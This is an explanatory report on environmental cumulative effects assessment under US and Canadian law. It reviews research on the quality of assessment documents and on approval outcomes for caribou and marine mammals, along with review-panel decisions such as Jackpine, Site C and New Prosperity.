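# The Empirical Track Record of Project-Level Cumulative Effects Assessment

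## What cumulative effects assessment is meant to do

An environmental impact assessment is a study of a proposed project's likely effects on the environment. A developer or public agency carries it out before a government decides whether to allow the project, which may be a mine, dam, road or wind farm. Cumulative effects assessment is the part of the study that covers the combined effects of the project and other past, present and foreseeable activities on the same surroundings. Americans usually call it cumulative impact analysis. Many countries require those proposing a project to do it.

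Governments require cumulative effects assessment because they permit projects one at a time, but a river or a caribou herd is affected by all of them. In 1969, when the United States Congress was considering the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the bill's main Senate sponsor, Henry Jackson, complained that the country kept making important environmental decisions "in small but steady increments" and so repeated its old mistakes. Schultz (2012), in *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA*, found that nobody used the phrase "cumulative impacts" in the hearings, but argues that the concern was present throughout. Decisions by more than 400 federal, state and local agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta, according to a government review cited in *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, a chapter of the 1990s handbook by the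 Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA.

### Who prepares the study and who decides

NEPA applies to federal agencies' own construction projects and to the permits and funding they give others, which together make up more than 100,000 actions a year according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). The level of review depends largely on significance, the judgement that an effect is serious enough to carry legal or practical consequences. If an agency has already found that a type of action normally does no significant harm, it can apply a "categorical exclusion" and write no assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) reports that agencies handle the great majority of actions this way. If no exclusion applies and the agency expects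 no significant effect, or cannot tell, it writes a short environmental assessment, which ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare a fuller environmental impact statement.

In the 1990s the Council on Environmental Quality put the typical yearly output at 45,000 environmental assessments and 450 impact statements. The ratio matters because a project that adds only a little to an existing burden is the kind that gets an environmental assessment, the shorter of the two documents. The Council warned that these assessments tend to underestimate cumulative effects.

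A company that wants a federal permit may draft the assessment itself, though the lead agency remains responsible for its contents and makes the decision. When the US Forest Service sells timber, it proposes the project, writes the assessment and approves the sale.

Canada had similar arrangements under the *Canadian Environmental Assessment Act* (1992; Department of Justice Canada), which came into force in 1995. The federal body with a decision to make about a project, called the "responsible authority", could delegate any part of the study but not the decision. Under the current law, the company writes an impact statement following guidelines that a federal agency issues for the project.

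Assessors cannot study everything, so they choose "valued components" to examine, such as a fish population, a herd, or a community's hunting. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012* (2018) sets out five steps. In scoping, the assessor decides which valued components to carry forward, what area and period to cover, and which other activities to count. In analysis, the assessor predicts the combined effect on each component. The assessor then looks for feasible ways to reduce the harm, judges the significance of what remains, and designs a follow-up programme to check whether the predictions were right and the remedies worked.

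### The legal definitions

The American definition dates from 1978, when the Council issued its NEPA regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines a cumulative impact as one that "results from the incremental impact of the action when added to" other past, present or "reasonably foreseeable" actions, regardless of who undertakes them. A Forest Service planner weighing a timber sale therefore has to count private logging in the same watershed. Under the regulation, "individually minor but collectively significant" actions can also produce a cumulative impact over time. The Council has since repealed its regulations, making the repeal final in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), but American practice developed under this definition.

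Section 16(1) of Canada's Act required every federal assessment to consider cumulative environmental effects "likely to result from the project in combination with other projects or activities", including those that "will be carried out" later. Read literally, this is narrower than the American text, because a reasonably foreseeable project may never be carried out. Canadian officials have closed much of the gap through guidance. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023), written for the successor statute, requires assessors to include future activities that are "certain", for instance because the developer has the necessary authorisations or is obtaining them. Assessors should generally also include activities that are "reasonably foreseeable", for instance because a developer has publicly disclosed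 an intention to apply.

Both definitions start from one project and work outwards, which can leave it unclear whether the assessor should measure the project's own addition or the sum. The Council was firm in its handbook that the assessor should measure the total effect of all actions, whoever took them, on a given resource, ecosystem or community.

### How harmless projects do harm together

Two projects that take water from the same stream show why combined effects matter. Suppose that withdrawals have no detectable effect on the fish as long as 30% of the dry-season flow remains. One project will take 40% of the flow and the other 35%, so each is harmless when assessed alone. Together they take 75%, and the fish population suffers devastating losses.

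Each assessor is right about their own project but leaves out the other, and the later assessor can more easily notice the omission. The later assessor can start from the stream's current state, with 60% of its flow, and see that withdrawing another 35 percentage points will leave too little. The earlier assessor can see the danger only by counting a project that does not yet exist. Under the Canadian guidance, the assessor should generally do so once the other developer has announced its plans. If that developer has announced nothing, the first withdrawal can be approved on an honest finding of no effect. The order of the projects also doesn't settle who is to blame, because if it had been reversed, the 40% withdrawal would have been the one that left too little water.

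A common shortcut also fails in this case. The Canadian guidance has assessors begin with the valued components that the project alone would still adversely affect, even slightly, after mitigation. Neither project alone affects the fish in the stream, so an assessor who applied the rule mechanically would drop the fish from the cumulative study before adding up the withdrawals. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada also wants assessors to include a component when the public or Indigenous communities have raised particular concern about cumulative effects on it, so the fish could still be included if someone had raised that concern. An assessor who had thought to choose the stream's flow as a valued component would also catch the problem.

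Specialists classify combined effects as additive, compensatory or synergistic. Additive effects sum, as when irrigation, household use and industrial cooling all draw down one aquifer. Compensatory effects offset each other. For example, if a mine's effluent reduces a fish population and a power plant's warm water increases it, a survey may find no change. Synergistic effects are larger than the sum of the individual effects, or different in kind.

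The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency illustrates synergy with a caribou herd that has two large blocks of habitat joined by a migration corridor. One block is mostly winter range with a small patch of summer range, and the other is the reverse. If loggers cut only the small patches, the herd loses little because it can still migrate between the large ones. If they cut only the corridor, the caribou are confined to one block or the other and must spend part of each year on its small patch. The herd shrinks, but some of it can survive. If loggers do both, the confined caribou also lose the small patches they depend on, and the land can support far fewer of them than the two separate losses would suggest.

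The stream is an example of a threshold effect, in which harm is slight or absent until stress reaches a certain level, then increases abruptly. An ecological threshold in this sense marks a change from which an ecosystem or population cannot easily recover. The Council used the word more loosely in its handbook, for the level of stress beyond which a "desired condition" degrades, a level that depends partly on what people want.

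It is unclear how much these categories help. The stream example falls into two of them, since the withdrawals are additive (40 and 35 make 75) but their effect on the fish is a threshold effect. The Council reproduced a list of eight types, from "time crowding" to "fragmentation", and acknowledged that researchers had never agreed on a standard list. The Canadian agency also treats classification as secondary to working out how the effects act on the valued component. It takes that point from Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig, the Canadian assessment specialists who devised the stream example. They had earlier helped to draw up a classification themselves, but came to find such schemes unhelpful. They object that a list of types makes cumulative effects look like a special class of effect, to be studied separately from ordinary ones. A fish population responds to everything that acts on it at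 once, so the assessor needs to work out the combined effect.

This seems right about the main task but slightly too critical of the labels. Masking, another type on the Canadian agency's list, is a label with a practical use. A power station's large plume of warm water can hide the effect of a smaller plume from a newer plant, so the newer plant appears harmless until the station closes. An assessor who knows the term has a reason to measure the river again after the closure.

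### Four questions about whether it works

Whether cumulative effects assessment works is really four questions, and the evidence answers them differently.

A reader can check whether a cumulative effects analysis is present by looking for it in the document. Judging whether the analysis is sound takes more expertise, because the reader has to decide whether the assessor counted the right activities, drew the boundaries widely enough and reached a conclusion that the data support.

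To judge whether the analysis changes the decision, one has to compare what assessors found with what officials then approved, refused or altered, and estimate what they would have done without the study. That estimate is always partly a guess. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026) reports many instances in which the NEPA process as a whole affected agency decisions. A developer who redesigns a project before applying, because an assessment is coming, may leave no trace in the file. Only counts continued for years can show whether a valued component, such as a fish or caribou population, survives.

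A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Officials may read a faultless study of the stream and approve both withdrawals anyway. If they refuse one, pollution from upstream farms that never needed a permit may still kill the fish. The fish may also do well despite a worthless assessment, because another law limits how much water anyone can take from the stream.

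A legislature can impose a procedural duty, which obliges officials to take certain steps before they decide, or a substantive duty, which restricts what they may decide. NEPA is procedural. An agency must take a "hard look" at the consequences of its proposal, but may then go ahead. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the statute prevents "uninformed -- rather than unwise -- agency action". In a May 2025 opinion, excerpted by the law firm Rieders Travis in *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* (2025), the court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". NEPA does contain broad language about living in harmony with nature, but according to Schultz, the court has ruled that this language does not bind agencies to any particular response.

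A purely procedural law such as NEPA therefore requires a reasonably sound analysis, but it does not dictate the decision or guarantee that the affected fish will survive. Americans who want to stop a harmful project outright need a substantive rule in another statute, such as the Endangered Species Act. This complicates the evidence on survival, since a species may have recovered because of that other statute rather than any assessment.

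Canada's 1992 Act went somewhat further. Under section 20, an authority could not permit a project if it was likely to cause significant adverse effects "that cannot be justified in the circumstances". This restricted the decision, but only loosely, because the Act let the government judge what the circumstances justified. If the authority did not rule out a justification, the project went to the minister for referral to a mediator or review panel, and the government could still approve it afterwards. Section 20 also set no minimum for the water in a stream or the size of a caribou herd.

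NEPA does not require agencies to keep fish in a stream, so its defenders can fairly object, as a point of law, to judging it by how many remain. But Jackson and his colleagues wanted agencies to have better information because they expected better decisions to follow, and the Council wrote that sustainable development would be impossible unless planners took cumulative effects into account. An agency can meet every obligation under NEPA and win in court while a caribou herd declines, leaving fewer animals for the people who hunt it.

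## What reviewers found in the assessment documents

Most of the evidence on cumulative effects assessment comes from researchers reading the assessments. In a content analysis, they answer the same questions about each document, such as whether the assessor defined the study area and which other projects the assessor counted, and then tally the answers. Two readers are more likely to disagree about whether a conclusion follows from the data than about whether a term appears, so findings about quality depend on who set the standard and how many people scored each document.

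### Assessments with no cumulative analysis

In the early 1990s, many American agencies left cumulative impacts out of their environmental assessments. McCold and Holman (1995), in *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, checked 89 assessments against the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations and found that only 35 (39%) mentioned cumulative impacts. According to an earlier conference version of the paper, agencies published all 89 in the Federal Register between January and June 1992.

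Those 35 assessments also had problems. In 8, the assessors stated that there would be no cumulative impacts and gave no evidence. In 5, they acknowledged potential cumulative impacts but called them insignificant, again with no supporting analysis. In 19, they covered some resources and ignored others. In 18, they listed other past, present and future actions, but only those similar to their own, and usually ones within their own agency's responsibility. These figures add up to 50, so some assessments had more than one problem. The first two groups appear not to overlap, which leaves at most 22 of the 89 assessments, about a quarter, in which any analysis could have supported the conclusion.

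The sample was tiny compared with the about 45,000 environmental assessments that agencies wrote each year, and it wasn't random. If agencies tended to use the Federal Register for their more prominent proposals, the other assessments were probably no better.

*Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments* (Burris, Knox and colleagues, 1997) reports a similar result from 30 assessments of various kinds of project. The term "cumulative impacts" appeared in 14 of them. Those 14 usually discussed the subject in general terms, without making clear the area and period studied or the method used.

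An assessor who wrote nothing about cumulative impacts may still have considered them and seen no problem. Burris and colleagues allowed for this, and suggested that assessors could simply record that they had considered cumulative impacts and found them insignificant. McCold and Holman were stricter and would have faulted that statement unless evidence came with it. Even without evidence, the statement would be useful because an agency uses an environmental assessment to justify not writing a full impact statement. If the assessment omits cumulative impacts, an outsider can't tell whether the assessor considered them at all.

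In *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements*, Cooper and Canter (1997) reviewed 33 full impact statements and found that documentation of cumulative impacts had improved since 1990 but remained inconsistent and sometimes inadequate. They recommended that assessors define boundaries for each resource, describe their methods and explain any decision to dismiss an impact as insignificant. The improvement applied to few decisions, however, because agencies wrote so few full statements.

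The Council was partly to blame. In its January 1997 handbook, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, it conceded that its regulations gave agencies very little direction on cumulative effects. Agencies had therefore invented their own procedures, "with mixed results". The handbook set out ten steps and summarised eleven methods, but it was not binding.

### What the analyses left out

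Later reviewers found that more of the documents they read addressed cumulative effects, and they turned to how assessors had handled them. *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues, 2026), published through the US Geological Survey, examined the NEPA analyses behind decisions that the Bureau of Land Management had completed before 2020 in Alaska and Colorado. The bureau manages federal land across much of the American West. Its assessors had frequently considered cumulative effects but had rarely included the elements that policy recommends, such as citations, an account of the methods and a statement of the analysis's scope.

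Assessors consistently covered air quality in more detail than other resources, perhaps because they could use numerical standards and established models. Much else in the assessments varied by local office and type of proposed action, so the results may not hold for the bureau's other states. Climate received less attention. In *Climate consideration in environmental effects analyses on federal public lands*, Whipple, Carter and colleagues found that 37% of the environmental assessments they examined considered the proposed action's effect on climate.

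The bureau can partly defend its site-specific documents because they often "tier" to a broader one, meaning that the assessor relies on an existing analysis of a larger area instead of repeating it. Rutherford and colleagues found the recommended elements more often in those broader analyses, so a thin paragraph about one project may have a fuller study behind it. But readers need to know the scope of both documents to check that the older study covers the new project, and the site-specific documents rarely stated their own.

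Canadian reviewers Baxter, Ross and Spaling had already made related complaints in 2001, after reviewing 12 Canadian cumulative effects assessments. *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) reports that their review found inadequate scoping, weak analysis, weak follow-up, and an approach too much like ordinary project assessment. The review also found that assessors carried forward only the effects they had judged significant for the project alone. This shortcut would miss the combined harm to fish in the example of the stream with two withdrawals. Baxter and colleagues instead recommended "context scoping", in which the assessor picks valued components according to how much stress they may face from all sources.

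Duinker and Greig complained that assessors keep cumulative effects too separate. In their experience, the usual practice was to complete a normal assessment and then "tack on" a token chapter. The same document can also deserve the opposite criticism, that it doesn't treat cumulative effects distinctly enough, if the separate chapter uses the same project-centred method as the others. Specialists still disagree about the layout. McCold and Holman wanted cumulative impacts on each resource discussed immediately after the direct ones, while Cooper and Canter wanted a separate part of the document. A separate part is easier for an official to find, but it also makes it easier for the assessor to treat the total effect as an afterthought.

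The most detailed scoring comes from the United Kingdom. In *Same Space, Different Standards*, Hague and colleagues (2022) collected 93 assessments of cumulative effects on marine mammals, written between 2009 and 2019 for projects in eleven industries. They rated each on thirteen attributes, from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong), for a total between 13 and 52. At least one further reviewer scored 36 of them. Agreement was reasonable for this kind of judgement, as the paired totals differed by 3.8 points on average and the lead reviewer did not score consistently higher or lower than the others.

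The average score was 24.9, which the scale labels "weak". Seventy of the 93 assessments were weak or very weak. Only four were very strong, all of them for wind farms with at least 20 turbines. The specific gaps resemble those in the American documents:

- In 43% of the assessments the authors did not state what area they had covered, and in 63% they did not state the period.
- In 85% they combined only similar stresses, such as construction noise with vessel noise, and never noise with the risk of a collision.
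- In 71% they judged significance by professional opinion alone.
- In only five did they clearly take account of uncertainty.

Fifteen assessments included some discussion of how different stresses might interact, but none included a formal analysis. Across all the assessments, assessors raised a potential source of disturbance 426 times. Half the time they dropped it before beginning their analysis, in some cases because the effect seemed insignificant in isolation and in others because they lacked data.

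Scores and length varied widely between industries. Assessments for fish farms averaged 14.6 points, close to the minimum, and contained about a sixth of a page on cumulative effects on marine mammals. Those for large wind farms averaged 35.2 points and 24 pages. The legal wording is nearly identical for most of the industries, but different regulators apply it. Hague and colleagues point out that regulators usually ask for less detail on small projects, so a low-scoring assessment may have met all of its regulator's requirements. But a regulator who excuses each small project from a full analysis may never see their combined effects on marine mammals.

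Assessments for large wind farms also fell short when reviewers held them to a stricter standard. Hague and colleagues had adapted their scoring from *Obligations and aspirations* (Willsteed, Jude and colleagues, 2018), which used 21 attributes to examine the assessments for nine very large wind farm projects in UK waters, concentrating on fish, shellfish and life on the seabed. Willsteed and colleagues concluded that the documents did not give officials the information they needed to manage cumulative effects, and that quality varied too much between assessments.

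An earlier British review is harder to compare. According to Hague and colleagues, Cooper and Sheate found in 2002 that 26% of assessments described cumulative effects qualitatively. The 71% that relied on professional opinion in the marine documents does not necessarily indicate a decline in rigour, because the other assessments in the older sample may not have been quantitative, and some may not have described cumulative effects at all.

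### How assessors dismissed effects above a threshold

Assessors who choose the right components and predict the effects well can still misjudge their significance. Clarke Murray, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, studied this step in ten recent assessments from British Columbia. They looked at findings of significance in general, not just those about cumulative effects. For each assessment, they recorded how the assessors reached their findings, whether the assessors used a numerical threshold, whether the predicted effect exceeded it, and what the assessors concluded. A threshold here is a number against which to judge an effect, not necessarily a point of abrupt ecological change.

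Assessors used such thresholds for fewer than 10% of the valued components and relied mostly on reasoned argument. They very rarely found an effect significant. Whenever a predicted effect exceeded a threshold, they argued that it was still insignificant. Some said the effect would be brief or local. Others pointed to uncertainty in the model, switched to a less stringent threshold, or noted that conditions had already exceeded the threshold before the project.

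Some of these arguments can be sound. A short exceedance in a small area may not matter, and a cautious model may overstate the harm. The argument from existing conditions is the troubling one for cumulative effects. Suppose earlier withdrawals have already reduced a stream below the 30% of its flow that the fish need. The next developer can call its own withdrawal insignificant because the stream was already below that level. Every later developer can say the same, and the argument becomes easier to make as the stream gets worse.

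Hegmann (2019) published a critique under the same main title. Hegmann had helped define the practice being criticised, as lead author of the practitioners' guide to cumulative effects assessment that Canada's federal assessment agency issued in 1999. The original team of nine replied in Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2019), *Response to Critique of "The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment"*. They said Hegmann had accused them of defaming practitioners, wanting to turn assessment into a scientific enterprise, failing to recognise its complexity, and overlooking regulators' independent review.

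Singh and colleagues answered the first charge by saying that the conflict of interest lies in the institutional arrangements and that they were not accusing practitioners of corruption. They answered the second by saying that they were criticizing the science that assessors use as evidence. Hegmann's objection would be valid if it was that measurement alone can't settle significance, because significance is partly a judgement about how much harm people should accept. Two careful assessors could weigh the same prediction differently.

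The charge about complexity is weaker. Singh and colleagues replied that complexity and uncertainty cannot explain why assessors judged the effect insignificant every time it exceeded a threshold. This seems right, because a model that may overstate harm may also understate it, and an even-handed assessor who doubted the model would sometimes conclude that the harm was greater than predicted. The evidence is still limited. With thresholds used for so few components in only ten assessments, there were probably few exceedances, and a larger sample might have included exceptions.

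To answer the point about regulators, Singh and colleagues compared developers' findings of significance with the regulators' final ones and found them identical in 93–95% of cases. They took this to mean that regulators, though financially independent, depend heavily on the information and analysis that developers supply. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because findings of significance were so rare. A developer and a regulator who each independently labelled a random 3% of effects significant would still agree about 94% of the time. A better test would measure how often regulators overruled developers who had dismissed effects that independent scientists consider significant. Still, regulators seldom changed a finding, which counts against Hegmann's reassurance.

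### Duinker and Greig's verdict

The best-known condemnation of Canadian practice is expert opinion. Duinker and Greig, who had spent about two decades researching, teaching, reviewing and carrying out cumulative effects assessments, wrote in 2006 that continuing with the kind then under way in Canada was "doing more damage than good". They said their argument rested on "career observations and experiences" rather than a formal review of documents, and gave this as a key reason for offering few examples of bad practice.

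They described six problems. Governments attach the analysis to single projects. Developers do only as much as they need to get approval. Scientists know little about ecological thresholds. Assessors separate cumulative effects from the project's own effects, and most do not really understand what cumulative effects are. Assessors also treat the future too casually, looking only a few years ahead, considering a narrow range of activities and trying to pick the most likely course of development.

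Duinker and Greig had some sympathy for the assessors on that last problem. Companies may keep their plans confidential, and in some cases, including an assessment for the Cheviot coal mine in Alberta, assessors could not obtain other developers' plans. Duinker and Greig wanted governments to make developers share relevant plans, and they wanted assessors to work through several possible futures instead of relying on one.

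Duinker and Greig argued that cumulative effects assessment does harm by giving false reassurance. Because the law requires it, people may assume that someone is looking after the long-term health of the caribou or the river. The content analyses support much of their diagnosis, including the focus on single projects and the poor treatment of time, but do not establish that the practice does net harm. To show that, researchers would need to compare regions with and without the requirement, or show that it made officials and the public less vigilant. Duinker and Greig did neither, so their claim is best taken as the considered opinion of two experienced insiders.

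### From documents to decisions and outcomes

Hague and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether higher-scoring assessments were more effective, though they thought it plausible. They also warned that they may have scored some assessments too low because the final document is often a summary of a long process. For example, a company might have moved a cable route away from a seal colony after an early discussion with the regulator, but a reviewer reading the finished assessment would see only the harmless route. Some scores could also be too high, since assessments with more pages scored higher and a consultant can add pages without influencing anyone.

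Some assessment documents are hard for reviewers to get. In England and Wales, the government's planning website removes the files on a major infrastructure project five years after the decision. For oil and gas fields, the regulator soon replaces the full assessment with a summary of one to four pages. Hague and colleagues found only one assessment for dredging and one for a pipeline, and could not say whether these were typical.

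These limits weaken some findings more than others. A missing cumulative analysis is fairly good evidence that the official decided without one, unless a regional plan or the official's own staff supplied it. A thorough analysis is much weaker evidence about the decision, because the official may have ignored it. Neither shows what happened to the animals. Hague and colleagues scored documents about seals and porpoises but did not count the animals, and they left it to future researchers to find out whether the uneven assessments had led to uneven protection.

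### What has improved since the 1990s

Assessors now seem to omit cumulative effects less often. Reviewers found the subject in 39% of the documents in one American sample from the 1990s and 47% in another, and "frequently" in the Bureau of Land Management documents from before 2020. The comparison is rough because the early samples covered many agencies, while the later one covered a single agency in two states.

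The evidence of improvement is firmer in parts of the United Kingdom, where Hague and colleagues applied one scale to ten years of documents. Scores rose by between 1.6 and 2.5 points a year for undersea cables, tidal power, wave power, and large and small wind farms, which is substantial on a scale that runs from 13 to 52. Scores did not change significantly for fish farms, harbours, oil and gas fields, or the decommissioning of oil and gas structures. Hague and colleagues suggest that the newer industries faced more pressure to improve. Renewable energy companies had also worked together on guidelines, and academic researchers had studied their effects.

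Guidance may have helped those industries, but it has not been enough elsewhere. In 1997 Burris and colleagues complained that assessors failed to give clear boundaries and methods, and the Council published detailed advice on both that year. In 2026 Rutherford and colleagues still reported that methods and scope were missing, and concluded that many of the historical problems persist. *Assessing cumulative impacts within state environmental review frameworks in the United States* (2009) used state rules and a national survey of programme administrators to identify 29 state programmes that required cumulative impact analysis. More than half had adopted specific procedures for it. But states with comprehensive and consistent environmental review rules did not always have extensive requirements or practices for cumulative impacts.

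The international literature is no more positive. Blakley and Russell (2019), in *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, searched four leading journals by hand and screened more than 1,300 database results to find 171 papers published between 2008 and 2018. They coded the papers for recurring themes and concluded that people working on cumulative effects assessment still did not understand the concept well, and that practitioners in many regions still needed legal and regulatory guidance.

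Blakley and Russell reviewed scholarship, so their findings are less direct evidence than a count of what assessors wrote. They included only papers in English and found that North America produced the most research, although Brazil has required cumulative effects assessment since 1986 and Mexico since 1988. They also cautioned that good practical work often appears in government and technical reports that academic searches miss.

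US agencies are still trying to improve the documents. *Developing a step-by-step process for assessing cumulative effects* describes the US Geological Survey's work with the Bureau of Land Management on a procedure for the bureau's land managers. These managers could already consult the ten steps that the Council published in 1997.

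## How often a finding of harm changed an approval

To learn whether officials act on assessment documents, researchers have to compare each one with the decision that followed. Canada is a good place to do this because its governments can refuse a project on environmental grounds. Caribou are a good test case because many herds are shrinking despite several laws protecting them, and the main cause is forestry, oil and gas, and mining in their habitat.

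### Sixty-five assessments involving caribou

Collard, Dempsey and Holmberg (2020), in *Extirpation despite regulation?*, searched the federal and British Columbian assessment registries for projects that might significantly harm caribou. They selected 65 assessments decided between 1995 and 2017, 29 of them federal and 36 provincial. Governments approved 64 of the projects.

The exception was Kemess North, a proposed copper and gold mine in British Columbia, which was refused even though the review panel expected no significant effects on the regional caribou herds. Collard and colleagues attribute the refusal to concerns about water quality, but the panel's own reasons were broader. According to the Kemess North Mine Joint Review Panel's *Kemess North Copper-Gold Mine Project Joint Review Panel Report Summary* (2007), the company wanted to put most of its mine waste into Amazay Lake, which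 has spiritual importance for local Indigenous people. Someone would then have to manage the site, possibly for thousands of years, to keep the water downstream clean. The panel doubted that anyone could guarantee this, and thought 11 years of mining was too small a return. The Government of Canada accepted the panel's advice.

Collard and colleagues found three rationales for the approvals, and some approvals rested on more than one. Mitigation was by far the most common. In all but 5 of the 65 assessments, developers promised measures such as avoiding construction during calving season or leaving a buffer around calving grounds. These promises usually allowed assessors to call the remaining harm insignificant, although there is almost no peer-reviewed research on whether such measures work for caribou. Assessors even called the Brule coal mine's effects insignificant, though they predicted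 that disturbance would eliminate what little moderately high-quality caribou habitat remained in the project area.

A second rationale was that economic benefits, such as jobs and tax revenue, outweighed the harm. Governments approved projects on this basis in 8 assessments where the predicted harm to caribou remained significant after mitigation. For the Murray River coal mine, for example, the company's own impact statement predicted significant harm to the endangered Quintette herd, but the federal cabinet ruled that the mine's effects were "justified in the circumstances".

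In 12 assessments (possibly 14, since the paper's federal and provincial counts add up to more than its total), assessors argued that the caribou were already gone or the land was already degraded. For a hydroelectric project on the Mattagami River in Ontario, they wrote that roads, existing structures and logging had left poor habitat. A developer could use the same argument to justify taking water from a stream that is already too low. The argument also leaves out recovery, because a new project on degraded land makes it harder for caribou to return. Indigenous groups contested the argument in four cases. At the proposed Midwest uranium mine in Saskatchewan, the assessors concluded from an aerial survey that woodland caribou were absent, but local elders said the area was critical habitat.

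Collard and colleagues' figure of 64 out of 65 includes projects for which assessors only initially predicted significant harm. In most cases, the assessors later decided that mitigation would address the harm. Officials faced a lasting finding of significant harm to caribou in only 8 cases, and they approved all 8. Assessors had therefore removed most of the potential objections when they judged significance, before officials made a decision. Clarke Murray and colleagues found that assessors explained away every exceedance of a threshold at this same stage.

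### Similar results in Nunavut and Yukon

*Can Environmental Assessment Protect Caribou?* (Cameron and Kennedy, 2023) examined every mining proposal that went through a full review in the northern territory of Nunavut from 1999 to 2019. Reviewers initially rejected some, but every assessment ended with the conclusion that the effects on caribou were not significant. Cameron and Kennedy attribute this to promises of mitigation and to the strategic use of scale, Inuit knowledge and consultation.

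The choice of scale also mattered in Yukon, another northern Canadian territory. In 2014 its assessment board played down the harm from the Fyre Lake exploration site by calculating that the site covered only 0.002% of a mapped habitat area for the Finlayson caribou herd. The board's map left out several active exploration projects and a working mine in the same area.

*Mining, Caribou, and Impact Assessment in Unceded Kaska Dena Territory, Yukon* (Cameron and Doyle, 2026) examines 92 projects that Yukon's assessment board reviewed between 2006 and 2024 on the land of the Kaska Dena, an Indigenous people whose territory covers about a quarter of Yukon. Two were mines, and almost all the rest were mineral exploration. The board recommended approval for 88 of the 92 (96%), and the Yukon government approved every project on which it issued a decision.

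The board predicted significant effects on caribou from 71 of the 73 projects that it thought overlapped with caribou habitat, then concluded in all but three cases that mitigation would deal with them. For the exploration projects in this group, it recommended 1,053 measures. Developers had written 57% of these as voluntary commitments. About a third were promises to do things like write a management plan or record caribou sightings, which do not directly reduce harm. The board acknowledged in one assessment that the effectiveness of mitigation, "although assumed, is unknown".

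The government sometimes weakened the stricter measures. When the board proposed banning helicopter flights near one herd's calving area until after 15 June, the government added "where possible". The board also had no fixed standard to apply. The federal government has a habitat disturbance threshold for boreal caribou, but Yukon's government has never set limits on the industrial activity its herds should have to tolerate. The board treats cumulative effects as background to a project instead of assessing them as effects of it.

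The board recommended rejection in the three cases where it decided that harm to caribou could not be mitigated. In 2012 the government overruled it on the first, an access road, but the company never finished the work. The developers of the other two withdrew before the government decided.

The decision on the Kudz Ze Kayah mine was closer. The federal government sent back the board's first favourable recommendation over concerns about caribou and Indigenous rights. The board's executive committee then split over whether the harm to the Finlayson caribou herd could be mitigated, but again recommended approval. The federal and Yukon governments approved the mine in 2022 and, after further consultation, again in April 2026. The Ross River Dena Council, one of the two Kaska governments in Yukon, had asked them to set a herd size below which they would revoke the approval, but the federal and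 Yukon governments called this unwarranted.

The Yukon percentage isn't directly comparable with Collard and colleagues' figure. Exploration usually does less damage than mining, so a high approval rate is less surprising. Cameron and Doyle also counted each assessment separately, and the 92 assessments covered only 45 properties. In 40 of them, the developer had split a larger development into parts or expanded it through amendments. A single site could therefore contribute several approvals without anyone having to assess the whole development.

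### When panels found significant cumulative effects

Independent review panels have sometimes found that a project was likely to cause significant harm, a finding that ordinary assessments avoid. Three panels did so in 2013 and 2014. Under the federal law of the time, the environment minister decided whether a project was likely to cause such harm, and if so, the cabinet decided whether the harm was justified.

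Shell wanted to expand its Jackpine oil sands mine in Alberta. The Jackpine Mine Expansion Project Joint Review Panel (2013), in *Shell Canada Energy, Application to Amend Approval 9756, Jackpine Mine Expansion Project*, refused to rely on the company's judgements about which effects on land and wildlife were significant. Shell had measured losses against such a large region that they looked small, and had used professional judgement instead of thresholds. The panel reviewed the evidence again using a threshold of 20% loss and concluded that the expansion, combined with other projects, would probably have significant effects on caribou, wetlands, old-growth forests, biodiversity, and Indigenous land use, rights and culture.

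The panel, which also had the powers of Alberta's energy regulator, nevertheless approved the mine under provincial law. It cited the economic benefits and noted that other mines nearly surrounded the site. It also said the expansion added only incrementally to some of the cumulative effects, most of which came from existing or approved projects. This reasoning shows how a finding of severe cumulative harm can make the next project easier to approve. Calling the added harm incremental was reasonable for some effects but not for the loss of wetlands, because the expansion alone would destroy more than 10,000 hectares of them, 85% of it peatland that nobody could restore. The federal cabinet also found the harm justified, according to the law firm Goodmans' *First Decision Statement Issued Under New Canadian Environmental Assessment Act*, and the minister imposed conditions on wildlife protection,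 mitigation and mine closure.

Site C was a proposed dam in British Columbia that would turn 83 kilometres of the Peace River valley into a reservoir. *Report of the Joint Review Panel* (Site C Clean Energy Project Joint Review Panel, 2014) found significant cumulative effects on fish, vegetation, wildlife, heritage and Indigenous people's traditional use of the land. Some of these effects were already significant without the dam. The panel also saw clear benefits, including large amounts of low-carbon power, and left the decision to elected officials. That October, the Government of Canada (2014) announced that the cabinet had found the harm justified and that the developer, BC Hydro, would have to meet more than 80 binding conditions. These conditions may reduce the damage from the dam, but BC Hydro cannot undo the damage from earlier development in the valley.

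The cabinet did refuse New Prosperity, a gold and copper mine in British Columbia. *Proposed New Prosperity Gold Copper Mine Project* (Government of Canada, 2014) reports that the review panel found significant cumulative effects on grizzly bears and moose, but only if the necessary mitigation was not carried out effectively. The key effects the panel listed, as quoted by the University of Calgary law blog ABlawg (2013), were on water quality and fish in Fish Lake, Indigenous land use and cultural heritage. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that a cumulative finding can stop a project. Docking Shoal is a clearer example, because the British government refused that wind farm over its combined effect with other wind farms on seabirds.

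Nobody outside the cabinet can be sure why it rejected New Prosperity and approved Jackpine, because the government published no reasons for either decision. Olszynski (2014) compared the two in *To Be (Justified) or Not To Be*. The prime minister had expressed concern about long-term damage to the water around New Prosperity, but Jackpine would do far more damage of that kind. Olszynski concluded that the only real difference seemed to be the government's strong support for the oil sands.

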